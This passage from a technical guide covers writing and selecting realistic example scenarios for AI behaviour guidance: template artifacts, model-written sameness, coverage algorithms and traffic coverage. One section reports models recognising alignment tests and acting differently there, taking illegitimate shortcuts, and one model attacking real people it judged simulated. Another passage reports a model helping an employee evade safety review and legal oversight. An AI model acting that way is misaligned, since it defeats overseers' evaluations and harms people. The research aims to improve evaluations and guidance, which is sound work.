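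## Turning combinations into realistic scenarios

Row 6 of the locked-account array consists of four levels. The account belongs to the user's child, the user is worried about safety, the model is a general assistant, and the user wants it to act. To turn this into a case, an author has to find words that a parent might really type. Here are three made-up results, one for each of the usual methods:

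| Method | Message |
|---|---|
| Fill the slots in a template | "As a worried parent, I need you to lock my child's account because I am concerned about safety." |
| Ask a language model | "Hi! I just found out that a stranger has been messaging my 12-year-old son, Ethan, through his gaming account, and I'm really worried about his safety. Could you please lock his account right away so this person can't contact him anymore? Thank you so much for your help!" |
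| Edit a real message | "can u lock my sons fortnite some guy keeps asking him where he lives" |

The template gives the author the most control. Changing the words in the slots produces the other rows, and two messages differ only where their levels differ, which is useful for some comparisons. For example, Ghosh and colleagues describe a study of bias that compares the sentiment of a model's answers to pairs of prompts differing only in the gender of the people mentioned. But the template leaves the danger unspecified. "Concerned about safety" could refer to a hacker, a predator or a child talking about suicide, and each needs a different response.

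The language model had to choose a particular danger, so its version has a clearer answer. The assistant should save the stranger's messages as evidence, lock the account, and explain how to report him. However, the model also made the boy 12, and the child's age isn't a dimension in the row. If the model usually picks 12, the set will have few or no teenagers, and the array won't show this.

The third message is the most believable, and a reader can infer the worry from what the man keeps asking. Suppose it started as "can u get my son back into fortnite he forgot the password and hes melting down". Changing the reason from a forgotten password to a safety worry also meant replacing "get back into" with "lock" and deleting the meltdown. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) call an edit confounded when it changes several variables at once, and they filter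 out such edits before using the results to evaluate explanations of a model's behavior.

Editing also requires real messages. Ghosh and colleagues considered these almost impossible to use in AILuminate because of users' privacy and the nature of the prompts. Real messages are easier to use for less sensitive subjects. For example, *RealityTest* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), checks whether AI systems disclose what they are when asked, and draws on how real users ask this in five languages.

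### Labels and hints

"As a worried parent" is a *template artifact*, a pattern that comes from the process of making the cases rather than from the situations they describe. The word "worried" appears in the message because the author's table has a level called "worry about safety". The parent in the third message never mentions being worried.

This matters if the label tends to appear with a particular answer. Suppose every example about a safety worry contains the word "worried", and the right response always includes an extra precaution. A model could learn to take precautions when it sees that word, and fail to take them for the parent who mentions only that some guy keeps asking where her son lives.

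Models do rely on cues like this. Karvonen and colleagues found that Google's Gemma model misread a short piece of code whose two inputs were named "max" and "min". The code returned numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it made this error in only 1 of 30. Gemma had apparently relied on what the names suggested instead of working through the arithmetic.

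Some examples should keep their labels, because people do say who they are when they think it will help. One of AILuminate's two personas is a user who knows a little about AI safety and might claim to be a safety researcher to get an answer. But the label shouldn't predict the response. For example, an author could include a worried parent who wants to get into her 19-year-old daughter's account, a request the model should decline.

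### Repeated frames and rewording

Templates also reuse the same sentence structures, as the fragments and templates in MLCommons' version 0.5 did. A result may then depend more on the sentence structure than on the situation.

In studies of social bias, the wording of a template can change how much bias is measured. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, reworded templates from earlier studies by hand without changing their meaning, then measured bias again on four tasks. The changes ranged from an 81% reduction when models judged whether one sentence follows from another to a 162% increase when they filled in a missing word. *The Tail Wagging the Dog* (2022) tested more models with more varied rewordings and reached consistent conclusions.

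Those models are old, but newer ones are still sensitive to wording. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva retold a conflict, some moral verdicts flipped. In one of Karvonen and colleagues' investigations, the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted" caused a model to turn a lighthearted comedy into a story of psychological decline. With "I love being accepted" instead, the story remained a comedy.

The setting can have the same effect. In another of their cases, a model helped an employee secretly get around a safety review and legal oversight. The investigation traced this to a line in the developer's instructions telling the model to be "direct, honest, and bold". An author who copies one set of instructions into every case might never notice that a line like this affects all the results.

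One fix is to plan the style of each message along with its levels. For the original nine-row array, an author could write row 1 as a plain question, rows 2, 3, 4 and 7 as long explanations, and rows 5, 6, 8 and 9 as hurried fragments. Every level of every dimension then appears in at least two styles, without any extra rows. Two styles wouldn't be enough, because any way of dividing the nine rows between them would leave at least one level in only one style.

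### Facts that don't fit together

None of the messages in the three versions of row 6 mentions a tool for locking a game account. Without one, a general assistant can only say that it can't lock the account and explain how the parent can do it, so the case doesn't cover acting on a child's account, as the author intended.

Combining levels mechanically makes such gaps likely, because the array doesn't include the facts that would make two levels possible together. Having a language model write the case may hide the problem, because the model can write a fluent message about a situation that makes no sense.

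It helps to write down the facts before the message. For row 6 they might be:

- The boy is 12 and at school until three.
- His mother's email address is on the account, and she is signed in on her laptop.
- The assistant can control the browser on that laptop.
- She saw the man's messages this morning and hasn't told anyone else.

The author can check these facts for contradictions and then write a message that mentions only what the mother would bother to type. The browser tool belongs in the setting, where the model can see it. The author can use the remaining facts to decide on the right response and to answer questions if the conversation continues.

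### Sameness in model-written cases

Language models can easily write thousands of cases, but the cases may be much more alike than they look. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They converted the responses to embeddings and measured the similarity between them, where 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction. For 79% of the model-request pairs, the average similarity was above 0.8.

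Using several models may not make the scenarios much more varied. The average similarity between responses from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrases "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching" when asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases. Two versions of Qwen produced exactly the same motto for a self-help page.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these numbers overstate the problem. Jiang and colleagues used responses to unrelated requests as their baseline, and such responses naturally have little in common. Schaeffer and colleagues used responses to the same request that expressed different ideas, and 20–32% of those pairs also exceeded 0.8. Much of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same request, but not all of it, because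 pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. Neither team collected human answers, so these studies don't show how much more repetitive the models are than people.

The two teams also disagree about a well-known example, in which models write a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues saw two groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new responses from 15 models and found a river in 80.5% of them, followed by a long list of rarer comparisons, including a sculptor, a pickpocket and a glacier. They summarize the variety with the effective number of ideas:

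$$N_{\text{eff}}=\exp\Bigl(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Bigr)$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of idea *i*. If all ideas are equally common, the formula gives the number of ideas. The result was 6.2 for the whole collection, but 1.9 for responses that offered a single metaphor.

An author can apply this formula to scenarios. Suppose a model writes 100 cases about children's accounts, of which 80 involve a stranger in a game and the other 20 each involve something different. The set has 21 different stories, but by the formula the effective number is about 3.

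Asking for many options at once may help. According to the critique, some models answered with a list of several metaphors, and 26 of the 37 comparisons appeared only in such lists. An author could therefore ask for 30 different ways a parent might come to worry about an account and choose from the list, instead of asking for one scenario 100 times. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably increased variety, though they measured this with embeddings and not by how useful the ideas were.

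Each model also has its own habits. One model that Karvonen and colleagues studied replaced a user's data with a sine wave when converting code to MATLAB. It did the same with other MATLAB requests, but never with R or JavaScript. In the metaphor study, five of the 15 models gave most of the menus. The most common metaphor after the river also seems to depend on the models. Weaving appeared in 13.6% of the new responses but only 3.3% of those from 43 older models, which answered a slightly different prompt.

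These habits are most misleading when they coincide with a level. If one model writes all the cases about children and another writes all the cases about partners, a reader can't separate the effect of the account's owner from the effect of the model that wrote the case, so each model should write cases at every level.

### How AILuminate got 24,000 prompts

MLCommons followed this principle for version 1.0 of AILuminate, when it replaced its templates with new prompts written by three hired suppliers. Each supplier wrote about a third of the prompts, spread evenly over the 12 hazards and two personas, so that the prompts for a hazard wouldn't all reflect one company's habits.

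Half of the 24,000 prompts are for practice and half for official grading. Each half has 1,000 prompts per hazard, which corrected version 0.5's imbalance towards hate. About 500 of each 1,000 use the *naive* persona, which asks for harmful content directly, and the rest use the *knowledgeable* persona, which adds misleading context.

After the change, suppliers could still use templates to write variants of a new seed prompt, as long as the variants weren't essentially the same prompt. They had to submit the template and an explanation when they did. They also had to record whether a language model had generated or translated any part of each prompt. With these records, a researcher can compare model-written prompts with the rest, or keep all the variants of one seed together. MLCommons encouraged suppliers to label features such as ambiguity and rhetorical style, but didn't require it.

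Ghosh and colleagues checked the results by comparing the prompts' lengths with those in two other collections, one from real chatbot users and one mostly synthetic. Fifteen volunteers also each checked 30 to 50 prompts for realism. The team reports that all the suppliers generally passed.

That makes 450 to 750 checks across four languages, enough to notice if a large share of the prompts were unrealistic but not to find a problem in one part of the set. Three suppliers, 12 hazards and two personas make 72 groups, so each would get only six to ten checks even if all the checks were in one language. Ghosh and colleagues also don't mention having the volunteers rate real prompts alongside the new ones, so it is hard to know what passing means.

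Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that, for the Hindi prompts, the core suppliers relied on machine translation and a lay understanding of Hindi-speaking culture. So MLCommons also commissioned Tattle Civic Tech, an organization in India, which worked with social workers, psychologists, journalists and researchers to write 1,000 Hindi prompts on hate and 1,000 on sex-related crimes. An author who needs realistic cases about an unfamiliar group of users could ask people who know that group to write them.

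### Models that recognize a test

Current models often recognize that an artificial-looking case is a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend.

A model can consider that it may be in a test without changing what it does. Anthropic has a narrower measure that uses tools to read the model's internal states and judge whether it treated a situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes a figure of 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier Claude models. Cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how the behavior changed, so readers can't tell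 whether to trust the results more or less.

Developers don't have to train this ability deliberately. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), from OpenAI, reports that during a stage of o3's training that came before any safety training, the share of alignment tests in which the model said it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Chinese models have also developed the ability, going from almost no test awareness to nearly the American level within months, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026).

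Recognizing a test doesn't always make a model behave better. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar real use. The tests involved long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide how to respond. All six models did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for those that most often misstated a test's purpose.

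Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the correct objective substantially raised its success rate, while telling it an incorrect one lowered the rate. A model's assumption about the test's objective may therefore matter more than whether it recognizes the test.

A small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2 seems to contradict this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts a model to take an illegitimate shortcut: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the figures were 57% and 53%. Peralice calls the work very tentative. Besides identifying the task as a test, the line specified that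 the test measured behavior, which is close to stating the objective.

Models can also mistake reality for a test. During an AISI evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often decided the people were simulated, for reasons that didn't hold up. It found similar results in models from other companies. The incident shows why Anthropic, in its constitution, asks Claude to behave as if the consequences may be real even when it suspects a test.

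These findings matter most to an author who tries out draft examples on a model. The template version of row 6 contains "parent", "child" and "safety" in one sentence. A model could easily treat it as a child-safety test and refuse, although the right response is to lock the account. The author might then add a rule to fix a problem that doesn't arise with real parents. A simple precaution is to ask the model, in a separate run, what the message is testing, and to rewrite any case where the answer names the dimension the author meant to test. This won't catch everything, since OpenAI warns that reasoning about being tested may stop appearing in a model's output.

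### Checks for artifacts

Several checks can find artifacts before anyone chooses the final examples. They work best on a pool of a few hundred cases, because a classifier can't learn from only a few dozen.

The most general check is to train a classifier to tell real messages from generated ones. The author collects equal numbers of each on the same topics, trains the classifier on part of the collection and tests it on the rest. An accuracy of 50% is no better than chance. With 200 test messages, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, so 60% would be fairly strong evidence of a difference. The author can then see which words the classifier relies on, but it might be using only length, since the model-written message about Ethan is more than three times as long as the edited one.

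All the variants of one template should go on the same side of the split, or the classifier can succeed by recognizing the template. The real and generated messages should also cover the same rows. Otherwise the classifier may tell them apart by topic rather than by writing, for example by learning that real users ask more often about their own passwords.

A second classifier can test whether the frame reveals the right response. The author deletes the words that express the levels, leaving something like "As a ___, I need you to ___ because ___". The classifier gets only this frame and predicts whether the right response is to help, ask or decline. If the model should help in 60% of cases, always guessing "help" is right 60% of the time. If the classifier is right 85% of the time, the frame contains a cue that a model could learn too.

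A search for near-duplicates can use embeddings, but a fixed similarity threshold is risky. A pool of 200 cases for one row has 19,900 pairs. If they behaved like the responses that Schaeffer and colleagues studied, a threshold of 0.8 would flag about 4,000 to 6,400 pairs even if all 200 cases contained different ideas. Sorting the pairs by similarity and reading from the top until the cases stop being repetitive is better. Searching for identical runs of five or six words also helps find stock phrases in cases that are otherwise different.

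The author should compare the cases' correct responses before deleting any of them. Two cases with nearly the same wording but different correct responses are a contrasting pair, and both should stay.

Finally, people can judge realism by reading a mix of unlabeled real and generated messages and saying which ones a person sent. The real messages provide a baseline, which AILuminate's spot checks seem to have lacked. If raters think a person sent only 80% of the real messages, then 75% is a good result for the generated ones.

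### Natural wording without losing control

The same raters can check whether each message still matches the levels the author chose. They read the message and its setting, without seeing the row, and fill in the four levels. If most of them write "child, safety, general assistant, action" for the message about Fortnite, the hints are clear enough. If they disagree about the reason, the author can add one more detail, such as what the man asked, and try again.

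This lets a case be both natural and controlled, as long as the user would plausibly reveal the level. But a man who wants to read his partner's messages will rarely say so, and most parents won't mention a child's age unless someone asks. Forcing these facts into the first message makes it read like a label again. The author can instead put them in the setting, such as an account record the model can see, or in a second message after the model has asked. If neither is plausible, the accurate level is "not stated".

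An author can also make small, controlled changes to natural messages. Karvonen and colleagues edit real prompts and sample 30 responses to each version, running 5 to 15 such experiments for each behavior they investigate. Each investigation costs one or two dollars, so an author could afford one for every example in a document. Some effects will still make no sense, as when minor changes to one prompt changed the name of a story's heroine from Sarah to Anna. An author should therefore compare each edit with a few rewordings that leave the facts unchanged before concluding that the edited fact mattered.

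How natural a case has to be depends on its use. Artificial wording can change the result of a test, so OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists a simulation of deployment alongside fixed test sets. Readers of guidance already know they are looking at an example. For them, it is probably enough that each level appears the way real users reveal it and that no incidental feature predicts the answer, and adding spelling mistakes helps little.

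A natural message also makes missing dimensions easier to notice. Changing "some guy" to "his dad" gives "can u lock my sons fortnite his dad keeps asking him where he lives". All four levels stay the same, but this may be a custody dispute or a mother hiding from a violent man, and the advice to report a stranger no longer fits. The template would have produced the same sentence for the stranger and the father.

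## Cutting a large pool of scenarios to a short set of examples

Suppose an author has 3,000 realistic cases about locked accounts and room for only twelve. There are about 10³³ possible sets of twelve, too many for any computer to compare. Faster methods choose one case at a time, either by counting what each case covers or by picking cases that are far apart in meaning. Both tend to discard some of the most instructive cases, which come in *contrast pairs*: two cases that differ in one fact and have different right answers.

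### Taking the case that adds most

To count coverage, the author makes a table with a row for each case and a column for each thing the set should cover, such as a clause of the guidance, a category or a pair of levels. A case should get a mark for a clause only if the right response would be different without that clause. Otherwise, long cases with many details get marks for clauses that barely apply to them.

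Choosing *k* cases that together cover as many columns as possible is the *maximum coverage* problem. If $S_i$ is the set of columns that case *i* covers, the value of a set of cases *A* is

$$f(A)=\Bigl|\bigcup_{i\in A}S_i\Bigr|$$

The *greedy* method picks the case that covers the most columns, then repeatedly picks the case that covers the most remaining columns. AETG builds covering arrays in much the same way, except that it can construct any row instead of choosing from a fixed pool.

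The greedy method doesn't always find the best set. Suppose there are 12 columns and room for two cases. Case A covers columns 1 to 6, B covers 7 to 12, and C covers 1 to 4 and 7 to 10. The greedy method starts with C because it covers eight columns. Adding A or B then covers only two more, for a total of 10, while A and B together cover all 12.

There is a limit to how badly this can go. Dutta, Gharesifard and Smith (2026), in *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control*, give the proof. The best possible *k* cases would close the whole gap between the current coverage and the best possible coverage, so at least one of them must close 1/*k* of it. The greedy method picks a case that adds at least as much. Each pick therefore leaves at most 1 − 1/*k* of the gap, and after *k* picks

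$$\frac{f(\text{greedy})}{f(\text{best})}\;\ge\;1-\Bigl(1-\frac1k\Bigr)^k\;\ge\;1-\frac1e\approx 63\%$$

The bound is 75% for two picks, and the example above reached 83%. For twelve picks, the bound is about 65%. It holds for a pool of any size. Filmus, Schwartz and Smal (2024) note in *Separating Coverage and Submodular* that the bound is tight, so no better guarantee is possible in general.

The proof assumes that every case takes up the same amount of space, that adding a case never lowers the value of a set, and that returns diminish, meaning a case adds no more to a large set than to a smaller set within it. Simple coverage meets the last two assumptions, even if some columns count for more than others. Weighting the columns is useful because 53 pairs of levels could otherwise outweigh four important clauses.

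The 63% is a share of what the best twelve cases in the pool would cover. If the pool has no case about a teenager's account, the selected set won't have one either, whatever selection method is used.

An author can often improve on the greedy result by trying swaps between chosen and unchosen cases. In the example with 12 columns, replacing C with the case that the greedy method left out gives full coverage. With twelve cases from a pool of 3,000, there are about 36,000 possible swaps, which a computer can check quickly. The author can also set a coverage target instead of a number of cases and add cases until they reach it, as *Submodularity In Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes. This shows how long the document would have to be.

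### Spreading the set out by meaning

Two cases can have identical marks and still describe very different situations. To account for this, an author can turn each case into an embedding, as Clio does with summaries of conversations, and choose cases whose embeddings are far apart.

The *k-center* objective does this by making the worst-covered case as close as possible to a chosen one. As Sener and Savarese (2017), in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, write it for choosing which images people should label, the task is to find

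$$\min_{|S|\le k}\;\max_i\;\min_{j\in S}\;\Delta(x_i,x_j)$$

where *S* is the chosen set and $\Delta(x_i,x_j)$ is the distance between the embeddings of *i* and *j*. Finding the exact answer is too slow for a large pool. The usual greedy algorithm starts with any case and repeatedly adds the one farthest from everything chosen so far.

The greedy algorithm's largest remaining distance is at most twice the best possible. Suppose every case is within *r* of one of the best *k* centers, and the greedy algorithm's *k* picks leave some case at distance *R* from its nearest pick. That case and the *k* picks are all at least *R* apart. Since there are *k* + 1 of them, two must be within *r* of the same center, so those two are at most 2*r* apart. Therefore *R* ≤ 2*r*.

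This argument needs a true distance, for which going through a third case is never shorter than going directly. One minus the cosine similarity, a common choice for text, isn't one, and *Whispering Wisely* (2026), which selects speech recordings for training, doesn't claim that its cosine measure is. An author can avoid the problem by scaling every embedding to length 1 and using ordinary straight-line distance, which gives the same picks as the cosine measure if both start from the same case.

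An example with 101 messages on a line shows why the greedy k-center algorithm favors outliers. At position 0 are 50 messages about forgotten passwords, at position 4 are 50 about lost phones, and at position 10 is one strange message. If the algorithm can pick only two messages, it includes the strange one wherever it starts. If it starts at 0, it leaves the 50 messages about lost phones without an example.

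Clustering with *k*-means would instead put the strange message in the same group as the lost phones, just as it would leave the hotel's few emergencies in a larger group. The message nearest the center of each group would then be about a forgotten password or a lost phone.

Outliers can fill most of a small set. *A Wholistic View of Continual Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) applied greedy k-center selection to photographs and got airplanes against odd backgrounds, an overexposed sunset, and cars and birds half hidden by bushes and fences. The algorithm selects ordinary images only after covering the unusual ones. Zhang and colleagues used a weighted version on their value conflicts to keep outliers, but they were selecting tens of thousands of scenarios.

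Several alternatives favor typical cases. *Facility location* chooses cases to maximize the total similarity between every case in the pool and its nearest choice. *Improving Task Diversity in Label Efficient Supervised Finetuning of LLMs* (Arabelly, Nemade and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a response to the outlier problem. *K-medoids* resembles *k*-means but always uses a real case as the center of each group. *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) used it to reduce 2,000 sequences of tool calls to 50 or 114 for a benchmark, and replaced any implausible choice with the next closest sequence in its group. An author whose reviewers reject a case could do the same.

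Neither approach always beats random selection. Gusev and Zaytsev (2026), in *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter*, tested whether a few datasets could reproduce a whole benchmark's ranking of models. For time series classification, the ranking from five well-chosen datasets out of 112 correlated 0.95 with the full ranking. For recommender systems, careful selection was barely better than random selection. These results concern test sets, but the paper also found that success depends on how well the numbers describing each item capture what matters. That is a serious problem for behavior examples.

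### One word that reverses the answer

The messages "My partner forgot her password and knows I'm doing this" and "My partner forgot her password and doesn't know I'm doing this" need opposite responses. But their embeddings are likely to be very close, because the messages are about the same subject and share nearly all their words.

*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its negation. Eight of nine embedding models rated the negation as more similar to the original than the paraphrase was, and the ninth rated them equal. In a larger collection, the models failed to place close paraphrases nearer than negations about 23% of the time.

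Training a model on negated and hedged sentences helps it tell opposite statements apart, but can make it worse at clustering. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) report that a standard model gave "Global warming is real" and "Global warming is a hoax" a similarity of 0.81, which fell to 0.39 after this training. The model's score on clustering tasks, which are close to what an author needs here, also fell, from 43.7 to 36.9. Some newer models still rate opposite statements as similar, according to *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026).

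Negation is only part of the difficulty. Sener and Savarese's theoretical argument for k-center selection assumes that the probability of each label changes gradually with distance, so a labeled image is informative about its neighbors. But people who write guidance look for cases near a boundary, where a small change in the facts changes the answer. In Sener and Savarese's bound, a new label helps only if it reduces the largest distance from any image to a labeled one, which the second half of a contrasting pair hardly ever does.

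Known labels are often a better basis for selection than embeddings. Arabelly and colleagues chose training examples by spreading them across task categories such as translation and summarization. This worked as well as or better than spreading them across embeddings. The locked-account cases already have labels for owner, reason, deployment and help wanted. The author can use coverage of these labels to decide which combinations need an example, and embeddings to pick a typical message for each.

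The distance measure can also weight differences by how much they matter. Keren and colleagues found that counting edits alone grouped together tool sequences that differed in important ways. They therefore made swapping one flight search for another add little to the distance, and swapping a search for a tool that changes a booking add much more. An author could likewise give more weight to a change of owner than to a change of deployment.

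### Keeping contrast pairs

The idea of a contrast pair comes from tests of language models. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020), experts made small edits to test items that changed the correct answer, to see whether a model's answers changed to match. *XSTest* (2023) uses the same approach to catch needless refusals, with 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe counterparts. For example, it contrasts "kill a Python process" with "kill a person".

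Contrast pairs seem useful for teaching as well as testing. *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to refuse political manipulation but still answer ordinary political questions. Including contrast pairs in the training data reduced wrongful refusals of the harmless prompts in a separate set of pairs from 32.9% to 4.2%, but it also reduced refusals of the harmful prompts from 91.9% to 87.7%. The training used thousands of prompts, and a pair in a document may have a smaller effect.

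Coverage counts undervalue these pairs of cases. Two locked-account cases that differ in one dimension share three of their six pairs of levels. If they differ only in a fact outside the dimensions, such as whether the partner knows, they share all six, and the second case adds nothing to the count.

The author could add a column for "shows that the partner's knowledge decides", but it takes both cases to cover it. The second case becomes more valuable once the first is in the set, so the assumption of diminishing returns fails and the 63% guarantee no longer holds. To avoid this, the author can enter the two cases as a single candidate that covers the column and takes up two places.

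Candidates then take up different numbers of places, so always choosing the largest gain can produce a worse set. For example, a pair that adds five columns would be chosen over a single case that adds four, although two such single cases might add eight. Dividing each gain by the number of places corrects this, but has no fixed guarantee by itself. Dutta and colleagues describe how to recover the 63% guarantee by repeating the process from every possible starting set of up to three candidates. With 3,000 candidates, that means about 4.5 billion starting sets.

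For a set of a dozen examples, it is easier to reserve a few places for contrast pairs and choose the rest for coverage. The pairs should address facts that readers would otherwise get wrong.

### A coverage table for the locked account

Ten of the twelve examples below come from the covering array, with requests to the workplace helper about a child's account excluded. The last two contrast with examples 7 and 2. The responses reflect one reasonable policy.

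| No. | Owner, reason, deployment, help wanted | Right response | New pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User, none, general assistant, explanation | Explain how recovery works | 6 |
| 2 | User, forgotten password, phone maker, action | Check that he is the owner, then send a reset link | 6 |
| 3 | User, safety, workplace helper, steps | Sign out other devices first, then change the password | 6 |
| 4 | Child, none, phone maker, steps | Ask the child's age before giving steps | 6 |
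| 5 | Child, safety, general assistant, action | Save the stranger's messages, lock the account, explain how to report him | 6 |
| 6 | Partner, none, workplace helper, action | Decline, and say that the partner must ask | 6 |
| 7 | Partner, forgotten password, general assistant, steps; she knows | Give steps for her to complete | 6 |
| 8 | Partner, safety (a hacker), phone maker, explanation | Explain how she can secure the account | 6 |
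| 9 | Child, forgotten password, general assistant, explanation | Explain how a parent can recover a young child's account | 3 |
| 10 | User, forgotten password, workplace helper, explanation | Explain how the company checks identity before a reset | 2 |
| 11 | Same as 7, but she doesn't know | Decline, and say that only she can recover it | 0 |
| 12 | Same as 2, but the account is his partner's | Send the link only to her own phone | 0 |

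The set covers all 53 valid pairs of levels and 43 of the 102 valid triples. The contrasts add no new pairs, so a program that counted only pairs would not have chosen them.

Only 11 of the 72 valid cells contain an example, and a reviewer needs to know why the others don't. Some gaps are accidental. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their pool has too few genuine biological and chemical risks because models refused to write them. López-Ávila and colleagues found that the usual way of generating refusals silently dropped 8,009 prompts, a fifth of their pool, and that these may have been the hardest ones. The table below gives a reason for every box without an example. Each box represents three cells, one for each kind of help.

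| Owner and reason | General assistant | Phone maker's chat | Workplace helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| User, none | 1 | Empty: as 2 | Empty: as 10 |
| User, forgotten password | Empty: as 1 | 2 | 10 |
| User, safety | Empty: as 3 | Empty: as 3 | 3 |
| Child, none | Empty: as 4 | 4 | Excluded |
| Child, forgotten password | 9 | Empty: as 9 | Excluded |
| Child, safety | 5 | **Gap** | Excluded |
| Partner, none | Empty: as 6 | Empty: as 6 | 6 |
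| Partner, forgotten password | 7, 11 | 12 | Empty: as 12 |
| Partner, safety | **Gap** | 8 | Empty: as 8 |

"Empty: as 3" means the author expects the principle in example 3 to settle the cases in that cell too. A reviewer can check this by changing the deployment in example 3 and asking whether the right response changes. "Excluded" marks the cells the author removed earlier. A separate note should cover a parent who asks the workplace helper anyway.

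The gaps are places where the author expects a different answer but hasn't written an example yet. The phone maker may be able to lock a child's account itself, which a general assistant often can't do. Example 8 involves a hacker, so it doesn't help with a man whose partner has gone missing after talking about suicide. That case is serious enough to need an example. If there is no room for a thirteenth example, the new one could replace example 10, which would leave only two pairs uncovered.

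## Measuring coverage against real conversations

The twelve examples about locked accounts include every valid pair of levels, but an author can't tell from this how many real conversations they would help with. Estimating that number requires a sample of conversations and a rule for deciding when a conversation resembles an example. Depending on the rule, the original nine-row set covers from a tenth of the traffic to all of it.

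### From single levels to whole cells

Coverage of combinations needs no traffic data, and the nine-row set without exclusions is the simplest set to measure. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) gives this formula for *t*-way coverage:

$$CC^t(D)=\frac{|D^t|}{|U^t|}$$

Here $U^t$ is the set of valid combinations of levels from *t* dimensions, and $D^t$ is the set of those in the examples. The table adds single levels and whole cells to the earlier counts of pairs and triples:

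| *t* | What it counts | Possible | In the nine rows | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Single levels | 12 | 12 | 100% |
| 2 | Pairs | 54 | 54 | 100% |
| 3 | Triples | 108 | 36 | 33% |
| 4 | Cells | 81 | 9 | 11% |

A coverage figure means little without its *t*, and even with it, an average can hide a weak spot. *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement* (Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker, 2021) gives an example with four on-off dimensions in which a set of tests covers 19 of the 24 pairs of levels, or 79%. The tests cover all four combinations of levels for two of the six pairs of dimensions, but only two combinations for one pair. The paper therefore also reports the lowest figure, here 50%. If the weak pair were the account's owner and the user's reason, an author should give the 50% more weight than the 79%.

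### Traffic coverage for an invented sample

Traffic coverage depends on how often each cell occurs. The shares below are invented for illustration.

| Dimension | Invented share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Owner | User 80%, child 12%, partner 8% |
| Reason | Forgotten password 60%, none 30%, safety 10% |
| Deployment | General assistant 50%, phone maker 30%, workplace helper 20% |
| Help wanted | Steps 60%, explanation 25%, action 15% |

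Suppose also that the dimensions are independent, so that a cell's share is the product of four numbers. (Real dimensions wouldn't be, since few people ask a workplace helper about a child's account.) Row 1, in which a user gives no reason and asks a general assistant for an explanation, then accounts for 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 3% of conversations. In general, traffic coverage is

$$T=\sum_{c\,\in\,R}p_c$$

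where $p_c$ is the share of cell *c* and *R* is the set of cells that resemble at least one example.

If a conversation counts as covered only when an example is in the same cell, the nine rows cover 8.8% of traffic. They don't include the most common cell, in which a user has forgotten his own password and asks a general assistant for steps. That cell accounts for 14.4% of traffic, so one example from it would cover more than all nine rows do.

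The author can fix this without adding a row by swapping "general assistant" with "phone maker" throughout one column and "steps" with "action" throughout another. Row 2 then becomes the most common cell, and every pair stays covered. The table shows the effect under three tests of resemblance.

| Test of resemblance | Nine rows | Nine rows after the swaps | Most common cell alone |
|---|---|---|---|
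| Same cell | 9% | 18% | 14% |
| Same owner, reason and help wanted | 26% | 41% | 29% |
| At most one dimension differs | 100% | 100% | 52% |

The two scores of 100% don't depend on the invented shares, because every cell is either a row in the set or one change away from one. Each row has eight neighbors that differ from it in one dimension, so a row and its neighbors make nine cells. Any two rows differ in three dimensions, so no cell can be within one change of both. The nine groups of nine cells therefore fill all 81 cells.

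That perfect score doesn't show that the example covers the conversation if the only difference is who owns the account, since steps for a user's own account may be wrong for his partner's. The author needs to know whether someone who had read the example would know what to do in the conversation. People can judge this for a few hundred conversations, and the author can then use the mechanical test that agrees with their judgments most often.

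An author can also weight the shares by how serious a mistake would be. Only 8% of the invented conversations concern a partner's account. If a mistake there is ten times as serious as elsewhere, these conversations make up 47% of the weighted traffic, and the author has good reason to write several examples for them.

### Distance between embeddings

An author who has no labels for the conversations can measure resemblance by the distance between embeddings. The coverage of *n* conversations is then the share whose nearest example is within some distance *r*:

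$$T_r=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\Bigl[\min_j \Delta(x_i,e_j)\le r\Bigr]$$
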